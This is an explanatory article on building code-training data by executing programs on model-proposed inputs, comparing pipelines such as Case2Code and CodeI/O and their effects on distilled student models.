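# Training data made by running programs on model-written inputs, and the risks of distilling from weaker and stronger models

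## Programs, language models and learning from another model's output

Synthetic training data is text that software generates for training a language model. One way to make it is to collect working programs, ask a language model to propose inputs for them, run each program on its inputs and store the outputs. A program record consists of a program, its inputs and its outputs. Developers can use thousands or millions of these records to train a model to predict what code does, or to write code that does a given thing.

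The language model writes only the programs' inputs, and the computer works out the answers by running the programs. A small model can therefore help make training data for a larger one. Most other synthetic data is written entirely by a model, usually a more capable one, and contains that model's mistakes and habits. How much of this risk remains in a program record depends on which parts come from the computer, which from people and which from a model.

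### Functions, inputs and outputs

A function is a named piece of code that takes in a value (or several) and returns another. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Case2Code*, give an example in the programming language Python that fits on two lines:

```
def func(a):
    return a + 5
```

The first line names the function and labels its incoming value `a`. The second line defines what the function returns. If someone calls the function with 3, 3 is the input and 8 is the output. The interpreter, which is the software that runs the code, replaces `a` with 3, does the addition and returns 8. It follows fixed rules and doesn't guess, so this function returns 8 for 3 every time.

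Hiding the program, the input or the output in a record turns it into an exercise. In output prediction, the output is hidden and the task is to work out what, for example, `func(3)` returns. In input prediction, the input is hidden and the task is to find a value for which the function returns 8. In program induction, the program is hidden and the task is to write a function that fits example pairs, such as one that turns 1 into 6, 2 into 7, 3 into 8 and 4 into 9. A function that adds five to every number fits those four pairs, but so does one that adds five to numbers below 100 and returns zero for everything else.

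### Training a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters at each position so that the token that actually follows becomes slightly more probable, whether or not the text is true. Training reduces $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. This quantity is zero when $p$ is 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

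Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a narrower set of examples. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's general-purpose GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python files from public repositories. GPT-3 solved none of their 164 test problems. The fine-tuned model, Codex, solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each, and further training on correct, self-contained functions raised this to 37.7%. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common form, each example pairs a prompt with a response, and the model is trained to predict the tokens of the response. The training computation is the same whether a person, a program or another model wrote that response.

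In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of copying a given response. The attempts are scored, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A computer can do the scoring where a problem has a known answer or a program has tests to pass. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes such a stage for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The stage used 3,995 questions, each with an automatic checker. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The checker only scores the attempts, so all the reasoning in the training text is the model's own.

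### Teachers, students and distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. That output can be either the text the teacher wrote or the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token.

The term "distillation" goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who wanted to transfer what large, slow networks had learned to small ones. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, they argued that a network's probabilities for wrong answers are informative. A network that recognises a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far smaller one to "carrot". A student network trained to match these probabilities learns something about which things resemble each other, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

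For language models, Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the quantity to reduce at each position as

$$-\sum_{a} q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c)$$

where $c$ is the text so far, $a$ runs over every possible next token, $q$ is the teacher's probability and $\pi$ the student's. Training on the teacher's text amounts to putting a 1 in place of $q$ for the token that the teacher wrote and a 0 for all the others. What remains is the $-\log p$ of ordinary fine-tuning.

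Suppose a teacher model predicts what `func(3)` returns, with probability 0.9 for "8", 0.09 for "7" and 0.01 for "35". A student trained to match these probabilities also learns that 7 is a more likely mistake than 35. If the student instead trains on text sampled from the teacher, it gets only one answer at a time, and on average one in ten is wrong. An interpreter's answer enters the training loss the same way as the teacher's text, as a target of 1 on a single token (if the answer is one token long), but the interpreter gets 8 by actually doing the addition in the function.

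A model can learn from another model's probabilities about things that are absent from its training examples. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the examples used to train the student. It at first missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because a single parameter made it too reluctant to answer "3". After they corrected that parameter by hand, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits, so a developer could not have ruled out this learning by checking that the training examples contained no threes.

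Training on a teacher's text requires much less access to the teacher than matching its probabilities, for which the developer needs those probabilities and, in the simple form above, a vocabulary that both models share. Anyone who can query a model and save its replies can train on its text. An early example is Kim and Rush's (2016) work on machine translation. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) summarizes their method in three steps: training a large teacher, having it translate the source sentences, and training a smaller student on the source sentences paired with those translations. The student improved by up to 4 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

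Laboratories combine training on a teacher's responses with training on the student's own. Alibaba's developers first trained the smaller Qwen3 models on responses from larger ones. They then had each student write its own responses and, for each token, adjusted its probabilities towards the teacher's. Song and Zheng explain that this second step is used because a student in use has to continue from its own earlier words, including its mistakes, and a fixed set of teacher responses doesn't cover most of those situations. The Qwen3 developers report that distillation gave better results for small models than their full four-stage training, in a tenth of the computing time.

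### Three benchmarks

Research on training with code relies on three sets of test problems. HumanEval, used for the Codex figures, measures whether a model can use a short description to write a Python function that passes hidden tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, which measures the same skill on 974 tasks for beginners, with three tests each. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of the same name, which measures whether a model can predict a function's output from its input, and find an input that gives a stated output, on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines.

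None of these benchmarks is a good guide to the best current models. Frontier models score 95% or more on HumanEval and MBPP, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), and most of the remaining errors come from faults in the problems. Frontier developers have stopped reporting scores on the two, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are stricter versions with many more tests per problem, but *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) treats these too as useful only for comparison with earlier work. The benchmarks still have a more limited use in comparing datasets. If a researcher trains the same model on two different datasets, a difference in scores is evidence about the datasets.

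Output prediction has improved just as much. In 2021 Austin and colleagues gave a model with 137 billion parameters the programs from MBPP and asked what they would return. It was right 16.4% of the time from the code alone, and no form of the question got it above 29%. It did better with two worked examples and no code than with the code and no examples, which suggests that it was hardly using the code. Five years later, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on much harder programs, mostly contest solutions. Without being able to execute anything, the best model was right on 93.0% of short runs and 77.0% of longer runs of the same programs. The result depended on the model writing out its reasoning, called a rationale, before answering. With reasoning turned down to the minimum, the same model was right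 on 46.2% of the short runs.

### What "weak" and "strong" mean

Researchers call distillation weak-to-strong when the teacher is less capable than the student, and strong-to-weak when the teacher is more capable. They often use size as a proxy for capability. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) defines strong-to-weak as distillation from a larger teacher into a smaller student, while *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers teachers that are "smaller or weaker" than the student.

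Size is a poor proxy for a model's strength, though. Before any fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat its 72-billion-parameter predecessor on 10 of 15 benchmarks and lost on the other five, so which model is stronger depends on the benchmark.

The same thing happens between models of equal size. WizardCoder 34B is a version of Meta's Code Llama 34B fine-tuned on data distilled from OpenAI's GPT models. Its reported HumanEval score was 73.2%, against 53.7% for the original. Gu and colleagues ran both on CRUXEval and found no comparable gain. Phi-1, a small model with a similar training history, beat most of the larger models on HumanEval but was among the worst on CRUXEval. So whether a model is "weak" or "strong" relative to another depends on the task. A teacher can be good at writing functions from descriptions but bad at working out what they return, and a student can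 learn the first skill without much of the second.

### From random programs to real ones

Learning from execution is older than today's language models. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) generated short random Python programs, ran them, and trained a network to read the code one character at a time and produce the output. One program starts from 8,584, adds 920 eight times, adds 1,500 and then 7,567, and prints 25,011. The programs took no input, so each had only one output to learn. With a careful mix of easy and hard examples, the network reached 99% accuracy on adding two nine-digit numbers. This figure somewhat overstates its ability, because the network was given the correct earlier digits each time it predicted the next one.

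Later work on program induction trained neural networks to infer a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to predict which operations the program contained, and used the predictions to guide a conventional search, making it at least ten times faster. *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) trained a network to write the whole program, which the paper called "synthesis", keeping "induction" for networks that produce the output directly. Its network got 92% of 205 real tasks from Excel spreadsheets right, against 34% for the best earlier network. Both groups built their training data without a language model, by generating programs in a small special-purpose language, choosing valid inputs by rule and running the programs on them.

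### Answers without a teacher

Devlin and colleagues turned to generated data because only a few hundred real spreadsheet tasks existed. By 2024 the reason was that powerful models could write training examples in any quantity, and developers were fine-tuning smaller models on them. Shao and colleagues objected that such data is expensive to produce and that the teacher model's ability limits its quality. They instead took functions that people had written and used a model only to propose inputs.

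One CRUXEval problem uses a function that removes every "a" from the end of a string, then every "e" from the end of what remains. For the input "xxxxaaee", the first step removes nothing because the string ends in "e", and the second removes the two e's, so the interpreter returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4, the strongest model that Gu and colleagues tested, answered "xxxx". If GPT-4 had been the teacher, a student model would have trained on that wrong answer as if it were right.

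Gu and colleagues built CRUXEval by having Code Llama 34B write about 102,000 functions and several inputs for each. They ran the functions on those inputs to get the correct outputs, then selected 800 short, simple cases. When they tested Code Llama 34B on predicting the outputs, it was right 46% of the time. If they had used its predictions as the answers, more than half would have been wrong, but they used the model only to write the functions and inputs.

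## How a code file becomes a training example

Unlike CRUXEval, larger training-data pipelines mostly start from code that people have published. Their developers collect programs, filter them, obtain inputs, run the programs, discard the bad records and turn the rest into prompts and responses.

Shao and colleagues used a model only for the inputs of their dataset, Case2Code. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CODEI/O*, used models at nearly every step. Models helped choose the programs, rewrote them, and wrote the responses that the student learns from. A function that limits a number to the range 0 to 100 shows how the two pipelines differ:

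```
def limit(x):
    if x < 0:
        return 0
    if x > 100:
        return 100
    return x
```

### Collecting and filtering programs

Shao and colleagues took their functions from The Stack, a public collection of openly licensed source code. The Stack consists of whole files, so they ran each file through a parser, a tool that splits code into its grammatical parts, and cut out the individual functions. They kept a function only if it passed three filters:

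1. It has no syntax errors.
2. It takes at least one input and returns a value.
3. It doesn't depend on third-party packages, or on anything outside the program, such as files or a network connection.

The function `limit` passes all three. A function that prints a greeting and returns nothing fails the second, and one that downloads a web page to count its words fails the third.

Because of the third filter, the developers don't have to install anything and can run the functions in a simple environment. But the filter excludes a lot of ordinary programming, such as reading files or analysing data with standard packages. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) were less strict. For their training method, Execution Tuning, they allowed common packages such as pandas (for tables of data) and matplotlib (for charts), and kept each function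 together with the imports and helper functions it needs.

Li and colleagues collected about 810,500 files, using models for much of the selection. Around 427,000 files came from an in-house collection. They had a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek try to complete a function from each file, and kept the files on which it succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, to remove code that was too easy or too hard for the model. Another 369,000 came from Python-Edu, a set of 7.7 million files chosen for their educational value. They used two DeepSeek models to sort these by topic, and removed files on standard algorithms, which the in-house collection already covered, and files that involved no real reasoning. The last 14,500 came from algorithm collections, mathematics problems and programming-contest sites.

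Both groups tried to keep test problems out of the training data. Shao and colleagues removed overlaps with benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP before they sampled any functions. Li and colleagues removed the problems they had used to make a benchmark from the programming site LeetCode. Even so, 21.5% of that benchmark's questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data, mostly because LeetCode reuses descriptions for related problems. The figure for CRUXEval was 0.1%.

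### Rewriting the files

Case2Code uses functions as written. Li and colleagues instead had DeepSeek-V2.5, a much stronger model, rewrite each file they had collected, because many were too messy to run on their own. The model moved the main logic into functions, removed printing, plotting and file handling, and added one main function with clearly defined inputs and outputs. It also wrote a description of those inputs and outputs, a question that the function answers, and a script for generating inputs.

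For `limit` this would change very little. The model might rename the function and add a question such as "How can a number be kept between 0 and 100?" Other files need so much work that the result is really a new program. One example in the paper is a file about estimating the shape of a road from a vehicle's acceleration. It contains no functions and would not run, because it has rows of dots where the data should be and one line sets the speed to the text "call above algorithm". DeepSeek-V2.5 turned it into a working function that calculates speed and vertical displacement. The new version omits the horizontal displacement, the smoothing of the data and the road profile itself, all of which the original file mentions.

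A person supplied the idea for this program, and a model wrote most of the code. The interpreter will still run the code correctly, but the outputs come from the model's version of the program.

### Obtaining inputs

Case2Code used InternLM2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to write the inputs. Shao and colleagues gave it each function's code and prompted it to analyse the argument types, then "write 10 different example inputs for the function". For `limit`, the model has to infer that the function takes an argument called `x`, which is probably a number, but it doesn't have to infer what the function returns.

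The prompt included one solved example, a function that joins a number to a piece of text, with inputs running in order from 1 and "a" to 10 and "j". The model's own inputs can be just as orderly. In one example from Shao and colleagues, the function returns the prime factors of a number, and the ten inputs are the numbers from 2 to 11. For `limit`, suppose the inputs include 3, 42, 250, -5 and "a".

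Writing inputs for about 2.3 million functions took some 500 GPU hours, or less than a second per function. The developers also tried writing inputs with Llama 3 70B, a model ten times the size. It needed about nine times as much computing per function, so they ran it on only part of the collection. This produced 700,000 samples instead of 1.3 million and took 4.5 times as much computing in total. For the same number of samples, the larger model's inputs were better for training.

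Li and colleagues didn't ask for inputs directly. The script that DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote for each program produces a new random input every time it runs. For `limit` it might look like this:

```
import random

def input_generator():
    return {"x": random.randint(-100, 200)}
```

The model writes the script once, and the computer can then produce hundreds of inputs with very little computation. The script determines what kinds of input can occur. This script will never produce "a", 2.5, or a number in the millions. In the road example, the script draws ten random accelerations between -10 and 10, but the measurements are always a tenth of a second apart.

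A third way to get inputs is to use a fuzzer, a program that varies inputs at random and needs no language model. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues combined fuzzing with tests written by Llama 3 8B to raise coverage, the share of a program's lines that the inputs cause to run. They then filtered the inputs by coverage and by how similar they were to one another. With `limit`, 3 and 42 run the same lines, so the second adds little, but 250 and -5 each run a line that no other input does. The resulting dataset had about 300,000 functions, with an average of six inputs each.

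*CWM* (2025), a report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes the same combination on a far larger scale. CWM is a 32-billion-parameter language model trained partly on execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what a program did. The team used fuzzing and Llama 3 70B to make inputs for Python functions found online, and traced more than 120 million functions.

### Running the programs

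The interpreter now runs `limit` on each of the five inputs. Together with the code, the results make up the program record:

| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 42 | 42 |
| 250 | 100 |
| -5 | 0 |
| "a" | TypeError |

The last input fails with a TypeError on the function's first comparison, `x < 0`, because Python has no rule for deciding whether text is less than a number.

Running the code takes much less computation than writing the inputs. Shao and colleagues executed and filtered all their functions in about an hour on 64 ordinary processors. If every function had all ten inputs, that is around 23 million runs, averaging a hundredth of a second of processor time each.

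Nobody has read these programs, and one might delete files, send data over the network or use up all the computer's memory. Developers therefore run them in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. A restricted Python environment was enough for Case2Code because the filters had already removed functions that access files or the network.

*CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) needed a much more elaborate sandbox because its programs were in 14 programming languages and used more than 5,000 software libraries. Each program can read the host machine's files, except some sensitive ones, but anything it writes goes into temporary memory and disappears afterwards. The sandbox first installs the libraries the program needs, with network access only to a list of trusted sources. It then cuts off all network access and runs the program, which may use up to 30 seconds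 of processor time and 30 gigabytes of memory. *CodeAlchemy* ran 288 of these sandboxes in parallel on 12 machines.

Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, so each run needs a time limit. Li and colleagues set theirs at five seconds. They also kept inputs and outputs under 1,024 bytes in total, with fewer than 20 items in any list and fewer than 100 characters in any piece of text. These size limits are far below what the computer could have handled, because a language model will later have to write the values out one token at a time.

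Execution traces need their own limits, because a two-line loop can produce thousands of steps. The CWM team also traced solutions that Llama 3.1 70B had written for programming-contest problems. They dropped any trace with more than 10,000 steps or a megabyte of data, which left 33,000 of the 262,000 solutions.

All these limits favour programs that finish quickly and return short outputs. A student model that learns from the records is therefore trained on few long computations, however many records there are.

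### Discarding bad records

Shao and colleagues discarded every function whose output was the same for all its inputs, including functions that failed every time. Such records contain almost no information about what the function does. They also discarded functions with very long outputs, which wouldn't fit in the text a model can read at once.

The rule about constant outputs can also remove good functions if the inputs are badly chosen. If the input writer had proposed only 250, 300 and 1,000 for `limit`, the result would have been 100 every time, and the rule would have removed the function from the dataset.

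Case2Code keeps inputs that raise errors as long as the function's results vary. Shao and colleagues argue that a failed call also carries information about the function. For example, the TypeError for "a" helps narrow down how `limit` works, because a version that began by converting its input to a number would have raised a ValueError instead, and a version that checked for text might not have failed at all. But an error may only mean that the input writer got an argument's name wrong, which reveals nothing about the function's purpose. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues discarded all inputs that caused errors.

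Case2Code includes about 1.3 million of the 2.3 million functions. The developers used 500 of those 1.3 million as a test set, for which GPT-4 wrote additional inputs, and the rest for training.

Functions that involve chance can produce outputs that a student can't predict from the code. If `limit` added a random number to its result, for example, the record for 42 might contain 57. Li and colleagues skipped functions that use randomness, such as those that import Python's `random` module. Their filter may not have worked exactly as described, since a sample prompt in their paper contains a program that begins with `import random`. That program never uses the module, so the import doesn't affect its output. Shao and colleagues list no check for randomness. A function that returns random numbers could pass their filters, because `random` comes with Python and the outputs would keep changing.

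Gupta and colleagues tested for consistency directly. They started with 4 million files that a model had rated at least 7 out of 10 for quality. They had a model rewrite each file to behave the same way every time it ran, and insert 15 to 25 statements that print what the program is doing, such as which branch it has taken or what value a variable holds. In `limit`, one of these might print that `x` is 250 and that the program has taken the branch for numbers above 100. They also had a model write a script with three to five tests for each file. They then ran every file three times, with the same starting value for any random number generator, and kept only those that printed the same trace each time.

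They report discarding about 75% of the files and put the size of the finished dataset, CodeTrace, at 1.3 million. Measured against 4 million files, however, that would be a loss of about two-thirds. The discarded files include both unpredictable programs and files that produced no trace, for instance because they crashed before reaching the first inserted statement.

Li and colleagues got usable records from about 454,900 of their 810,500 files, or 56%, almost the same proportion as in Case2Code. The yield varied widely by source, from 38% of the Python-Edu files to about 70% of the in-house files and 96% of the small collection from algorithm and contest sites.

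### Turning records into prompts and responses

Case2Code is a dataset for program induction, so the prompt contains inputs and outputs, and the response is the function. For each record, Shao and colleagues picked a random selection of the input-output pairs and inserted them into one of about ten templates that they had written by hand. A finished prompt for `limit` could look like this:

```
limit(x=42) == 42
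limit(x=250) == 100
limit(x=-5) == 0
limit(x="a") raises TypeError

Write a function that produces these
outputs from these inputs.
```

The response is the original code of `limit`, copied from the file its author published. The input writer's text appears only in the prompt, as the values 42, 250, -5 and "a", so different inputs would not have changed the response.

The task can be easier than pure induction because the sample prompts in the paper also give the function's name. A name like `greatest_palindrome_size_odd` reveals a good part of the answer even without the input-output pairs. Names can also mislead, as with `division`, which returns prime factors.

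Li and colleagues used their records for output prediction and input prediction. The prompt contains the question, the code and either an input or an output, and the model predicts the other. If `limit` has to return 100, then 250 is a correct input, and so is any other number from 100 up. They used at most three input-output pairs per file from the in-house collection, six from Python-Edu and ten from the other sources. This produced 3.5 million examples, split about evenly between the two tasks.

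DeepSeek-V2.5 responded to each prompt with a rationale in ordinary language, ending with an answer. Li and colleagues considered building the responses automatically from execution traces, but decided against it because text made from fixed templates would be more rigid than free explanation, and because input prediction would require running functions backwards, which there is no practical way to do.

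About half of the answers in the CodeI/O data are wrong. The developers could check every answer because the interpreter had already produced the correct outputs, and they found that 50.0% of the answers were right for input prediction and 51.8% for output prediction. They kept the wrong ones because removing them lowered the student's average benchmark score. The student therefore trains on some examples in which the program runs correctly and the input has a known output, but the reasoning in the response leads to a different output.

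A second version of the dataset, CodeI/O++, also uses the interpreter's results as feedback. When DeepSeek-V2.5 gave a wrong answer, the developers told it so and had it try again. For input prediction, they also told it what its proposed input had returned. If it had proposed 50 as an input for which `limit` returns 100, they would tell it that the result was 50. The second attempt corrected about 16% of the wrong answers in input prediction and about 10% in output prediction. The final response contains the first attempt, the feedback, the second attempt and a verdict on that attempt, so a wrong second answer is marked as wrong.

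The type of response also affects how much text a model has to write. For Case2Code, a small model wrote one short list of inputs per function, and no model had to write the responses. For CodeI/O, a large model rewrote about 810,000 files and then wrote 3.5 million rationales, not counting any second attempts.

In the table below, "person" means that the material comes from published code or from the developers. A model may have written some of the published code, and none of these pipelines can rule that out.

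| Pipeline | Program | Inputs | Outputs | Wording of the task | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case2Code | Person | Model | Interpreter | Person | Person: the original function |
| CodeI/O | Person, rewritten by a model | Script written by a model | Interpreter | Person (template) and model (question) | Model: rationale and answer |
| Execution Tuning | Person | Model and fuzzer | Interpreter | Person | Interpreter: trace and output |
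| CWM, function traces | Person | Model and fuzzer | Interpreter | Person | Interpreter: trace |
| CodeTrace | Person, rewritten by a model | Model | Interpreter | Person (format of the trace) | Interpreter: trace, at points chosen by a model |

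## What the student is trained to predict: outputs, inputs, programs or execution traces

Let $p$ be the program in a record, $i$ an input and $o = p(i)$ the output. Students trained on the same records can practise quite different skills, depending on what they have to predict. This function doubles a number until it reaches at least 10:

```
def grow(x):
    while x < 10:
        x = x * 2
    return x
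```

### Four tasks from one record

Output prediction means finding $o$ from $p$ and $i$. For `grow` and 3, the student has to double 3 to get 6, double 6 to get 12, and stop. There is one right answer, and the student can reach it by following the code line by line, without knowing what the function is for.

Input prediction means finding an input $i'$ for which $p(i') = o$. If `grow` returned 12, the input could have been 12, 6, 3 or 1.5. A developer therefore has to mark the student's answer by running the program on it rather than comparing it with the recorded input. *CodeCrash* (2025) tells the model in its input-prediction prompt that several answers may be right and that it should give only one. Predicting an input can also be much harder than predicting an output. If a program multiplies two large prime numbers, the student has to factor the product to find the input, but only has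 to multiply to find the output.

In program induction, the student writes a program $p'$ that fits the input-output pairs $(i_1, o_1), \ldots, (i_m, o_m)$. For `grow`, these might be $(3, 12)$, $(5, 10)$ and $(40, 40)$. Shao and colleagues also require $p'(i) = p(i)$ for inputs the student hasn't seen.

*Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment* (2025) classifies output prediction as deduction, input prediction as abduction (reasoning from a result to a possible cause), and program induction as induction.

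The fourth task is trace prediction. The student again gets $p$ and $i$, but has to write the whole sequence $(a_1, s_1), \ldots, (a_T, s_T)$, where $a_t$ is the line that runs at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the values of the variables at that point. The interpreter supplies the correct line and values for every step. A rationale for output prediction can describe the same steps in any wording, and the interpreter can directly check only the answer at the end.

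A student trained on one of these tasks will probably get better at it. Results differ a lot on whether it also gets better at writing code, or at reasoning about things other than code.

### Predicting outputs and inputs

One program in the CodeI/O dataset finds the smallest number of coins that make up a given amount. For output prediction, the amount is 25 and the coins are worth 1, 4 and 7. In its rationale, DeepSeek-V2.5 considers using three, two, one or no sevens and correctly answers 4. For input prediction, the model is told only that the result was 4. It makes up amounts and sets of coins and works out the result for each until it reaches 13 with coins of 1, 2 and 5. That answer is right (5 + 5 + 2 + 1), but the student also trains on a mistake in one of the discarded attempts. There the model puts the minimum for 6 with coins of 1, 3 and 4 at three coins, when two threes are enough.

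Li and colleagues trained each student first on the 3.5 million CodeI/O examples and then on 1.18 million general instructions and responses. For comparison, they trained the same base models on only the general instructions and responses. They tested the students on 14 benchmarks, of which three measure output or input prediction and the other eleven cover mathematics, science, logic, reading and common sense. The table shows average scores over all 14, and its last two columns show the gain from CodeI/O (without the revised answers of CodeI/O++) for each group of benchmarks.

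| Student | Second stage only | CodeI/O | CodeI/O++ | Gain on 3 execution tests | Gain on 11 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 54.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 51.2 | 52.1 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder v2 Lite 16B | 51.6 | 53.6 | 53.5 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.5 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

The students improved on tests unrelated to code, but three of the four gained only about one point. Qwen gained more, mainly on a reading test that involves arithmetic (70.7 to 76.4) and a test of applying unfamiliar rules (38.7 to 44.3).

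Other first-stage datasets helped Qwen less. With about the same number of examples, it averaged 55.0 after training on questions and answers from the web, 55.2 after mathematics problems and 55.0 after questions about code. Larger versions of the web and mathematics sets, with 11.6 and 14 million examples, raised its average to 55.6 and 56.0. After training on 7.7 million raw Python files, it averaged 54.8, the same as without a first stage.

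Some of this advantage could have come from the teacher, since the responses in the web dataset came from models weaker than DeepSeek-V2.5. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V2.5 write new responses to 3.5 million of the same questions. The two students they tested, Qwen and LLaMA, did better when trained on this new version than on the old one, but still worse than when trained on CodeI/O. The new version and CodeI/O had the same teacher and number of examples, so the remaining difference comes from the questions.

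However, the rationales matter more than the code. Qwen still averaged 56.8 when Li and colleagues removed the program from the prompt and left only the question about it. When they trained it to write the program from the question, with no rationale, it averaged 54.9, which is almost no gain, although this version had far fewer examples because each question has only one program. Most of the general improvement therefore depends on text that DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote, even though about half of the rationales end in a wrong answer.

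Li and colleagues also trained Qwen on each task separately. The average score was 56.1 with input prediction alone, 56.4 with output prediction alone, and 56.7 with a mixture of about the same size, too close to rank them. On CRUXEval, training only on input prediction raised Qwen's score for predicting outputs from 60.0 to 64.5, not far below the 65.6 it reached by practising outputs directly. Training only on output prediction did not improve its score for predicting inputs, which went from 61.3 to 61.1. This may be because, as in the coin example, the model finds an input by guessing one and working out the result, so it practises output prediction on the way.

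Training on far less data also gives much of the gain. Qwen reached 56.6 when trained in a single stage on the general instructions mixed with a tenth of CodeI/O. Mixing in the whole dataset gave only 55.9, and Li and colleagues suggest that so many CodeI/O examples would crowd out the instructions.

### Rewarding correct execution

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CodeReasoner*, examined 50 CRUXEval problems that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong. In 47 of them, the model interpreted the code correctly but made a mistake while working through it. For example, one function replaces certain letters for as long as the text contains an "a". Given "biec", which has no "a", it should return the input unchanged. The model described the loop correctly, but then wrote that "biec" contains an "a" and answered "boic".

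Tang and colleagues argue that datasets such as CodeI/O contain too little practice at this step, because their programs look like real software but do very little. One of their examples is a class made up mostly of short methods that store and look up names. For their own dataset, they had a model write a small test program for each method of Python's built-in data types, such as lists and text strings. Random settings determined whether the program should nest its calls, use other methods, or contain loops and conditions. They then ran every program and discarded those that failed or returned more than 50 characters. People contributed only the list of methods and the rules.

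Tang and colleagues first trained their student on a stronger model's rationales, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the interpreter's output. The second stage was meant to shorten rationales, which tend to become long and repetitive after fine-tuning, and to help the student handle new kinds of question. They report that a seven-billion-parameter student improved on earlier methods by 27% to 40%. A 14-billion-parameter student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on average.

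A reward for the final answer has a weakness. If a function returns either true or false, a student that guesses will be right about half the time, and the update will reinforce whatever reasoning came before the guess. CodeThinker, the method of Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, rewards the steps as well. The student divides the program into blocks and states what the variables hold after each one. Its score for the steps is

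$$R_{\text{steps}} = 2 \cdot \frac{\sum_{t} w_t \prod_{j \le t} \delta_j}{\sum_{t} w_t}$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 if block $j$ and its values match the real run and 0 otherwise, and $w_t$ is a weight that grows with the number of paths through block $t$. The product becomes zero at the first mistake and stays there, so nothing after a mistake earns anything. The student gets two more points for the right final answer, but only if every block was right. Suppose a program has three blocks with weights 1, 2 and 1, and the student gets the second one wrong. It scores $2 \times 1/4 = 0.5$, whatever its final answer. A perfect response scores 4.

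Qin and colleagues compared several methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, using the average of three output-prediction benchmarks. The model scored 70.4% before further training, 73.3% with CodeI/O's method, 79.2% with CodeReasoner's and 82.6% with CodeThinker. CodeReasoner's lead over CodeI/O was about six points, much less than Tang and colleagues' percentages suggest. CodeThinker's dataset has only 9,142 examples, from 651 functions. The functions come from LeetCode, as do some of the test problems, though Qin and colleagues removed any function whose code was very similar to a benchmark's.

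CodeThinker also raised accuracy by an average of 5.3 points on mathematics, without mathematical training data, and by 3.1 points on code reasoning in 17 programming languages. Practice at execution may account for only part of these gains. Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on worked solutions by Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, and could have picked up some of its general reasoning habits.

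Nearly all of these results come from short, self-contained functions. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) argues that CRUXEval's simple programs make models look better than they are. Inputs and outputs in real programs can be so complicated that the paper's prompts had to supply their structure, leaving the model to fill in only the values.

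### Writing the program

Program induction, the task in Case2Code, is hard for models that haven't been trained on it. GPT-4 solved 90.2% of HumanEval but only 43.6% of the Case2Code test. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned InternLM2-7B on Case2Code and raised its score from 25.6% (with four worked examples in the prompt) to 44.5%, slightly above GPT-4's.

Case2Code also tested whether its data helps models write code from descriptions. It compared training on a three-to-one mixture of Case2Code data and the instruction data behind WizardCoder with training on the instruction data alone. InternLM2-7B scored 64.6% on HumanEval with the mixture and 49.4% without it, and LLaMA3-8B scored 64.8% and 49.8%. The mixture also gave higher scores on HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+, although training on Case2Code data alone lowered MBPP+ scores.

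There is a simple explanation that would have nothing to do with inputs and outputs. The responses in Case2Code are functions that people wrote, and a model that trains on more Python may simply get better at Python. Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the prompts and keeping only the functions. They trained LLaMA3-8B on each version in turn, mixed with the same kinds of general text and code:

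| Training of LLaMA3-8B | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Case2Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 20.1 | 29.2 |
| Functions only | 38.4 | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| Functions with prompts | 47.6 | 40.9 | 42.6 |
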